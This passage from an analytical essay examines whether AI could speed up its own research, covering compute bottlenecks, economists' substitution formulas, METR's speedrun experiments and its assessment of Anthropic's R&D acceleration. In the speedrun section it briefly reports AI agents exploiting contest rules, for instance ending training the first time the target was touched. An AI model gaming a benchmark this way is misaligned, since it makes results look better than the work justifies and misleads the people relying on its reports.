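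There is also a dispute about how new the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts. Mestre thinks a more plausible explanation is that experts steered the search more than the announcement suggested. If so, the 21-hour figure doesn't include all the human learning behind the result. Comparing it with the Copenhagen team's four years is also unfair, because the team was studying the system as well as looking for it.

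Drug trials show how long the later stages can take. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib, one of the best-documented AI-designed drugs, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule. People first took the drug in November 2021, and the results of a small phase 2 trial, an early test of whether a drug works, came out in June 2025. The trial's 71 patients each took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks.

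So waiting for the body to respond took up only a small part of those three and a half years. The rest went on earlier safety trials, recruitment, approvals and analysis. Better organisation could shorten some of these steps. But a larger trial still has to follow, and trials for this disease often treat patients for a full year.

New drugs have typically taken eight to ten years to get from their first human trial to approval. If finding a candidate used to take four years and trials took ten, cutting the search to 18 months would shorten the total from 14 years to 11.5. AI could save far more time by picking drugs that work, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

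Trials can go much faster than usual, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Moderna and its partners chose their vaccine's design in two days in January 2020, and it received emergency authorisation in the United States that December. Governments paid for factories in advance, the companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and the virus was so common that results came quickly. The design took less than 1 percent of the total time, so producing it instantly would have saved only two days.

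Enrolling more patients can also shorten some trials. Suppose researchers need to observe 200 heart attacks to tell whether a heart drug works, and 2 percent of patients have one each year. They then need 10,000 patient-years of data, which they can get by following 2,500 people for four years or 20,000 for six months. But if the drug takes two years to have any effect, the six-month trial will end too early to detect it.

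### Why accuracy matters more than speed

A company that can't test every molecule in a laboratory has to rank most of them by a simulated score. It could buy more computers to score more molecules, or improve the simulator. A simple calculation shows how much each would help.

Measure both the score and the true quality of a molecule in standard deviations above the average, and let r be the correlation between the two. If both follow a bell curve, a molecule that scores s is on average only r · s better than average in reality. Let m(N) be the highest score that the company should expect among N molecules. The expected gain from choosing the top scorer is then

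gain = r · m(N).

| Molecules scored | m(N) | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.6 | Gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.38 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 1.83 | 3.65 | 5.48 |

With r at 0.3, scoring a million molecules instead of a thousand raises the gain from 0.97 to 1.46. Doubling r to 0.6 raises it further, to 1.94, with only a thousand molecules. To reach 1.94 with r at 0.3, the company would have to score more than ten billion molecules.

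The calculation favors the fast, inaccurate simulator because it assumes r stays the same however many designs the company searches. In practice, a larger search also finds more of the simulator's mistakes. For example, a large search for fast walking robots may find a design that scores extremely well because it gains energy by pushing its foot through the simulated floor. A search of a thousand designs might have missed it.

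Even a few real tests greatly improve the result. Suppose the company scores a million molecules with r at 0.3, then tests the ten best in a laboratory that makes no errors. The expected gain rises from 1.46 to about 2.8. If it tests the best thousand, the gain is about 4.1, fairly close to the 4.86 expected from the best molecule of the whole million. Even a poor simulator is therefore useful as a filter, as long as somebody can afford the follow-up experiments.

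### Learning without new data

Some critics think the need for outside evidence limits self-improving AI more generally. Their usual example is model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) says this happens when models trained on the output of earlier models gradually stop reflecting the variety of the original data.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and two colleagues have made the most mathematical version of the argument. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that writes text with probabilities Q, and a successor R that learns only to predict that text. The successor's average error is

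H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is, and D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from the old model. Training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when R equals Q. A perfectly trained successor is therefore an exact copy, with no improvement at all.

Simulated research can lose knowledge, starting with the rarest, if each generation learns only from a random sample of what the last one produced. An item that appears an average of once per sample has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next one. Once it disappears, it can't come back, because later generations have no other source.

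Zenil and colleagues don't conclude that self-improvement must stop, and the latest version of their paper withdraws a stronger claim, that the share of outside data must always stay above some fixed minimum. In their model, each generation combines a share of outside data with what it carries over from the previous generation. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error falls to 1 percent after 99 generations and keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The share can therefore shrink towards zero without leaving a permanent error, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit.

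Outside correction can come from sources other than human text. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules determined who had won. Zenil and colleagues also count laboratory experiments and programs that check mathematical proofs as outside correction. They think a self-improving system needs a way to build explicit programs, equations or theories and find out whether they are wrong. They say leading AI developers already build some of this into their systems, so the paper's case against pure language models applies only partly to those systems.

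*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that collapse also affects larger models and can begin with very small amounts of synthetic data. But Zenil and colleagues point out that such results depend on the training method. Models that replace old data with their own output can collapse, while those that keep the old data and add to it can avoid this. A company has no reason to discard its human data, so these results are a warning against doing so more than a forecast.

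Without an outside check, improvement can also be shallow. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mostly improved style, fluency and terminology, and did much less to make the translations faithful to the original.

In Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of what AI researchers and chip engineers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI models, says there are too few experts to design them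 and that rushing would "just produce slop".

Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that people show it is possible to learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Davidson expects AI to find a similarly efficient way of learning, after which a small sample of human work might be enough for each new skill. The teenager has already had about 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, so driving requires more experience than those 20 hours. But AI models also start with a lot of general knowledge, and nobody has shown that they need a whole new dataset for every skill.

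Reed's argument is also weaker than the word "bottleneck" suggests. He expects the need for data to delay an explosion by several years. That would make a forecast of months wrong, but the delay is still very short compared with the decades it takes to train and replace a generation of researchers.

### Fewer and better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect fast thinkers to need fewer experiments than people do. They suggest on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that clever researchers could find answers in old data, replace a slow test with many quick ones, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. Engineers already do this when tests are expensive. Programmers try things constantly because mistakes do little harm, but the designers of a space probe think for years and pack as many experiments into it as they can.

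Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their example of thinking instead of testing. During an eclipse in 1919, astronomers confirmed that the sun's gravity bends starlight as much as general relativity predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists had waited eight years for this test but lost nothing, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Their dates are slightly off. Einstein finished the theory in 1915, and eight years before the eclipse he had only an earlier version, which predicted half the correct amount of bending. It supports their point that he found the right value by working on the theory, before anyone had measured it. But he had also been confident enough in the wrong value to want astronomers to test it.

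Their other main example is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all of a person's DNA. They say it was expected to take 15 years and $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is only 1.15 times faster than planned. The last two years are better evidence of a speed-up. If more than half the work was done then, it went at least five times faster than in the first 11 years, thanks to better machines and methods.

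The cost of reading a human genome, which had looked like a fixed obstacle, fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2019. But that took 18 years, during which engineers had to build and test several generations of machines. The Human Genome Project's 2003 sequence also left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, and nobody published the complete version until 2022. Much of that delay was spent waiting for machines that could read longer pieces of DNA.

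Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, because a machine can read millions of fragments at once and a computer can put them together. Some questions can't be divided like that. If a thousand patients each take a new drug for a month, they provide about 83 years of data in total, but researchers can't learn from that data what the drug does in its second month.

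## How research speed depends on computing power

AI research doesn't have to wait for patients, as medical research does, but its experiments still need time on chips. These experiments are often small versions of the training that produces a finished model. If machines did all the thinking, the pace of research would depend on how far extra thinking could make up for a fixed supply of chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this dependence on chips the best objection to the idea that AI progress could keep accelerating through software improvements alone.

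### Where the computing power goes

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model will help. They test it on a small model, then on larger ones to see whether it still helps, and only then risk using it in a full training run. They also use compute to generate training data and to train models that their company never releases.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, based on press reports of figures the company had shown investors. Only about $500 million of that went to the training runs that produced released models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) made the same comparison for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

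| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest includes the cost of generating data, so it is not all experimental compute. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because one video model accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated training compute. Without that family of models, the share falls to about 12 percent. These figures are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while jobs fail or wait for one another.

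A laboratory with OpenAI's split spends about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spends on final training. If it used all of that other compute for trial runs, it could do nine at full size or 900 that each used a hundredth of the compute. How much research it can do therefore depends heavily on how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer.

Artificial researchers also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper gives no figure for the share itself, so it is hard to say how much compute this takes away from experiments.

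### A ceiling on speed

Economists often use this formula for anything produced from two inputs:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. Each equals 1 today. The number α sets the weight of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is between 0 and 1.

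Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and ρ at −1, this limit is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so an endless supply of researchers would only double the speed. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

At ρ = −1, this formula is the same as the one for the research cycle, with half the time spent thinking and half spent on experiments. At values nearer zero, researchers can change how they work, for instance by planning for longer and running fewer tests.

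| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The last three rows hardly differ with ten times the labour, but their ceilings differ widely. With a fixed supply of chips, doing thirty years of AI research in six months, a 60-fold speed-up, would require ρ to be above about −0.17.

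Davidson sets α at 0.5 throughout. If a company divides its research spending sensibly, α equals the share that goes on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be 7.6 instead of 32.

Nobody had measured ρ for AI research when Epoch AI raised this objection, so it used the figure for American factories, about −0.4, which would cap the speed-up at just under sixfold. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for estimates from the wider economy.

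In reality, compute is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds in 2026. Holding K fixed in the formula isolates what better software could do by itself, before anyone has had time to build more chips and power stations.

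### What four laboratories chose to buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' spending to try to estimate how replaceable compute is. They collected 27 company-years of figures, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

The method relies on changes in price. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to that of researchers. A laboratory that needs a fixed amount of compute for each researcher will keep the same mix and save money, while one that can use compute in place of people will buy much more of it. Economists call the size of this response the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if above 1.

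Whitfill and Wu first counted compute in arithmetic operations. Measured this way, compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories had responded by buying much more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute would lead laboratories to use about six times as much per researcher. If compute and researchers could replace each other that easily, there would be no ceiling on research speed.

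The second version counted experiments at the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though the price per operation fell. Laboratories still spent a larger share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

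These results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when λ, the return on extra researchers, exceeds β, which is the same condition given earlier for self-improving software. If σ is below 1, runaway growth is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model only if β is negative, meaning that the field gets easier as it advances. They consider that implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause runaway growth.

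The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which the analysis is supposed to track. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI's research compute that year was closer to nine times its training compute, if only final runs count as training. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimates, but a ratio that drifted over the years would.

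There is also some reason to distrust the first version. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to roughly zero. The disagreement does at least show the need to find out whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

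The history of language models offers some evidence that they do. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that improvement came from. They took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy.

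Most components saved less than half the compute, and some saved almost nothing. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as one from 2012, but when the researchers tested the changes together, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

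Much of the missing improvement seems to depend on how much compute is used. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. They were replaced by the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once and has an advantage that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this advantage at about 77-fold for the amounts of compute used in 2017. For 2023 amounts, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to an early kind of transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between bigger models and more training text adds a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels.

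Together with 2.6-fold from everything else, this gives a total improvement of about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the two changes that depend on scale 88 percent. These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The total is also still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

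If this account is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was the growing benefit of two old ones. A laboratory with no new chips would lose that growth. It might also overlook good ideas, since a method that works very well in a large model can look ordinary in a small test. A team at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, concluded that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

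The transformer does not fit that conclusion well. In Gundlach and colleagues' own small tests, a modern transformer needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target. Researchers could hardly have missed that advantage, though they would not have known how large it would become.

The historical record is also a biased sample. Researchers found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If their compute had stayed fixed, they would have looked harder for methods that work at a fixed size, and we can't tell from the record how many they would have found.

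Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if compute had been held at a fairly low level. This suggests that progress would be slower on fixed chips. But the paper also shows that the same history can support the opposite view. If each increase in scale makes new methods worth using, a laboratory that stopped buying chips today would have many more undiscovered methods to find than one that stopped in 2012.

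Epoch AI adds that better training data may explain most of the improvement people credit to algorithms, and that different statistical assumptions could change the estimates almost tenfold. Even if compute is strongly linked to past progress, it may not explain every change of pace. METR has found that faster compute growth did not cause the recent acceleration.

People have looked hard for improvements at a small, fixed scale in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) describes the contest as a small-scale version of the first stage of training. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026.

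So fixed chips have not prevented rapid progress in this contest. However, the contest measures training time, so faster code counts even if it does the same amount of calculation. Many of the early gains also came from techniques that people had already invented elsewhere. From January 2025, when most contributions were original, training time still fell by a further 57 percent in 15 months, a speed-up of about 2.3 times. No single contribution was worth more than 8 percent.

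### What money buys from an automated researcher

The speedrun is also useful for comparing people with AI agents. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that budget and less above it. The measure includes the cost of the agents' experiments as well as the cost of running the agents, so it is more useful here than a test that counts only working time.

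METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two of the leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that improved training time by 9.8 percent in total. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every contribution, then raised the estimates because the model's figures for those six records were too low. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

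The cost hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. This means β in the equation for diminishing returns was close to zero over this range, very different from the figures for chips or the whole economy. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates leave out much of the time contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas.

METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. Each had 32 chips for its experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4 percent faster.

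These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR blames this partly on its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to so many chips that they had little reason to be careful. It thinks a thriftier set-up would cut costs but wouldn't lead the agents to much larger improvements. The human contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". At this scale a good idea is cheap to test, so the agents' large bills reflect how they search more than any shortage of chips.

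GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Some of the agents' changes exploited the rules, for example by ending training the first time the model touched the target. But the contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the ideas good enough to accept. The maintainer also liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 had found by studying where its training runs lost time. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models.

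The agents were also competing against a record that already included some improvements by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The Decoder notes that the newest models could change the results. The speed record set by Prime Intellect's agents doesn't settle whether they do, because a record doesn't measure the resources used to set it.

### The apples within reach

Agents that start well and then get stuck fit a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both of METR. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can reach them all. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the money spent on each picker and r the rate at which each finds apples per dollar. The share left on the tree is

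h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H),

where H stands for humans and A for agents.

Suppose agents can find only 30 percent of the possible improvements, but find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The agents lead at first, but people with the same budget overtake them when both have found about 29 percent. A manager who could use both would do best to switch from agents to people after the agents had found about 22 percent, because the next dollar would then buy more improvements from a person.

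In this model, running an agent twice does not double the progress, because the second run searches where the first has already made the discoveries. A better agent produces a jump in progress, after which research returns to its old pace until an even better agent arrives. This differs sharply from the usual assumption that better AI makes research permanently faster.

Karpathy's autoresearch tool is one of Cunningham and Shetty's examples. In about two days it tried some 700 changes to a small training program and kept about 20, mostly minor adjustments, which together cut the time to reach a standard level of performance by about 11 percent. In the speedrun, two improvements by AI systems saved around 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, saved 21 percent and has since spread to much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty give no firm estimate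 of the agents' contribution, valuing it at about a week of professional work in one passage and a month in another.

They expect agents to find the first and largest stage of training especially hard to improve, because testing whether a change works at full size takes so much compute. Testing better instructions and tools for finished models takes much less, so agents should be able to make more of those improvements.

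The model does allow self-sustaining acceleration. If agents pick apples that help to build better agents, each generation can reach higher than the last. Progress then speeds up if every doubling of the agents' ability leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation. This requires many improvements just above the current reach, and nobody knows how many there are. The simple version also treats the tree as fixed, but a discovery like Muon may add a branch of easy improvements for agents to pick. Then people and agents would help each other more than the equation allows.

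### Ways to get more from the same chips

Davidson thinks the figures from factories overstate how much compute limits research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, but forecasters apply them to increases of a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, because companies eventually reorganise to suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise in days or weeks, while factories take years.

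His strongest reply is that a fixed number of chips doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the speed whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling rises as the software improves.

This fails if experiments must grow along with the largest models. Laboratories would then use a more efficient method to train a more capable model, and a test at a hundredth of that model's size would need as much computing power as before. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. His point is good but not decisive, because laboratories also hired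 very quickly over those years and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the growth in scale was itself producing much of the progress.

The other replies are that AI could learn more from small experiments and choose them better. How much better choices can help depends on whether good ideas follow any pattern. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares possible designs to points on a landscape. If the value of every point is an independent random draw, reasoning can't improve the choice of what to test, and research goes only as fast as testing. But a clever researcher can rule out whole regions without testing them if nearby points have similar values. AI research must have some pattern, because small experiments can predict some things about large models.

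Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current and former researchers at leading AI companies thought of such ideas in March 2024. They imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The middle columns show their guesses about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, and the last column shows the overall pace of AI progress that their answers imply.

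| Researcher | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than removing bugs | more than removing bugs | about 3.3 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 3 to 10 |

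Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a queue of experiments waiting for chips. Another doubted that anyone could choose experiments much better than competent people do now, because the results are so noisy. A more hopeful researcher thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing more of those would help a lot. They agreed that the time it takes to write code often limits small experiments, and that AI would remove this limit, but some methods work only in large models.

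With 900 times the labour, the production formula gives a tenfold speed-up at ρ = −0.2 and a threefold one at about −0.6. Most of the researchers' answers are below ten, so they fit the economists' estimates at least as well as Davidson's view that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. The comparison is a little unfair to Davidson. In the imagined scenario, compute kept growing at its usual rate, so a company that made ten years of progress in three would have had only three years of compute growth. The copies were also no cleverer than the staff they replaced. In a separate survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the typical one.

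Davidson also argues that the economists' figures must be wrong because they imply absurdly low ceilings on how much research can speed up. He thinks trillions of superhuman researchers would surely speed up progress more than tenfold. This comes close to assuming the answer, as he partly admits when he says that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite limited compute, better software alone could have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

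To measure this directly, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues suggest that a laboratory give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest varying the number of AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

The version with agents would be cheaper, and it would also be the most informative because it could test much larger increases in labour. If α is 0.5, doubling a team's labour on fixed compute makes it 1.40 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0, a difference that no realistic trial could detect. A hundredfold increase would make it six times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and ten times as fast at ρ = 0. A company could achieve an increase that large by running more agents, but not by hiring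 more people for one team.

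## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

No AI company has published an experiment like that, but Anthropic has let outsiders study its internal records. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

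Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. A doubled pace is not necessarily evidence of this, because a better tool might make all researchers permanently twice as fast, but no faster.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's estimate and held some 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR could see data including test scores of unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

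The main measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The index estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

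METR's overall judgement is a little vaguer. It compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR accepts that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

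Much also depends on unreleased models. As thezvi points out, the released models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Their scores make a single jump much less plausible. But forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits quite well. There are too few models to choose between the two.

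Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's own reasons why the estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. However, the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. That last point is about the future, so I would give more weight to the reasons the estimate may be too high.

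### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls the estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or one big research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but none would have kept it going for a year. This makes AI the most natural remaining explanation, although several lucky breaks in a row would look much the same on a graph.

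There is another candidate that METR's point about training compute doesn't rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, their company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

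If labour and R&D compute both double, on top of their usual growth, progress also doubles. Doubling labour alone would make progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so the extra labour explains a little under half of the speed-up. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50 percent.

The extra compute over the past year seems to be a result of AI too, since the company bought it to keep faster researchers supplied. But this doesn't support the idea that software progress can keep accelerating by itself, because somebody still has to build the chips.

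Readers can't check METR's 80 percent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was entitled to remove anything not already public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it. The full version sent to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the matter.

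There is some reason to think that METR wasn't simply telling its host, Anthropic, what it wanted to hear. Anthropic's safety policy imposes extra duties once AI has doubled the pace of progress. In its public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's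 view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

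Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence about much higher speeds. The figure for American factories implies a ceiling of nearly six times the original speed, so a company working twice as fast could be well below that ceiling and see no sign of it.

### Productivity reports and lines of code

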